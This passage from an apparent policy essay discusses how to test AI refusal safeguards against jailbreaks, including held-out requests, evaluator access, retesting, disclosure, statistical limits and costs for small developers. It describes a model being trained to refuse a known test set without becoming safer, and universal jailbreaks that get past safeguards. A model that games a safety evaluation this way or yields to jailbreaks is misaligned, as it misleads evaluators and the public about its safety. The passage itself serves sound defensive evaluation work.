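If the provider knows the 6,000 requests in advance, it can train the model to refuse them without making it safer in general. The testers can largely avoid this by publishing the categories and the rules for writing requests, then writing new requests for each test. FAR.AI already keeps some of its attacks secret. The testers could also run an old, published set alongside the new one. If the model refuses 99.9% of the old requests but only 97% of the new ones, the provider has probably trained it on the old set.

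Keeping the requests secret also prevents outsiders from reproducing the result. A second testing organisation could repeat the test with the same sealed requests, and both could publish them once they are no longer in use. This only partly solves the problem, because the second organisation needs as much access to the model as the first. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Until somebody defines it, the public has to trust whichever testers the provider admits.

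Attackers will also find new methods after the model has passed. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore recommends that, before release, developers plan regular reassessments. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month limit for repairs was short enough. That limit would be too long for a harm that somebody could cause within days.

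Retesting after a confirmed jailbreak also depends on somebody reporting the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. The requirement should therefore make the provider accept such reports and protect the people who make them. With these additions, the sample can cope with improving attackers as long as the provider controls the model. The objection stands for open-weight models, because the provider can't repair copies that people have downloaded.

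Rare but severe failures are the hardest problem. Khlaaf objects to measuring software safety as if failures were random, like those of worn-out parts. Software fails systematically, when particular conditions trigger a flaw in the design. In a language model, the trigger may be a single prompt that a failure rate doesn't reveal, which is why the sample requirement also calls for ten testers to search for such prompts. Even if none of the ten finds one, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed is 26%. If 100 testers found none, it would still be 3%, so the testers don't fully answer Khlaaf's objection. For the worst harms, a provider needs protection that doesn't depend on finding every bad prompt, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

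The cost would be hard on smaller developers. At $150 an hour, 1,000 hours of testing cost $150,000, and the testers could spend another $300,000 on computing and other resources. A provider with three configurations could pay $1.35 million, and would pay again after each change that triggers a full test. A regulator could reduce this burden by exempting models that cannot help with the harm, which often costs less to show. After a small change, the developer could repeat only the affected tests. A shared repository like the one Tamponi and colleagues propose would also save each developer from designing its own tests.

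These measures would help most small developers, but not those whose models are capable enough to be dangerous. FAR.AI says the defences these developers need already exist, but that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. The objection still holds for these developers, although the harm from a jailbreak doesn't depend on the size of the company that released the model.
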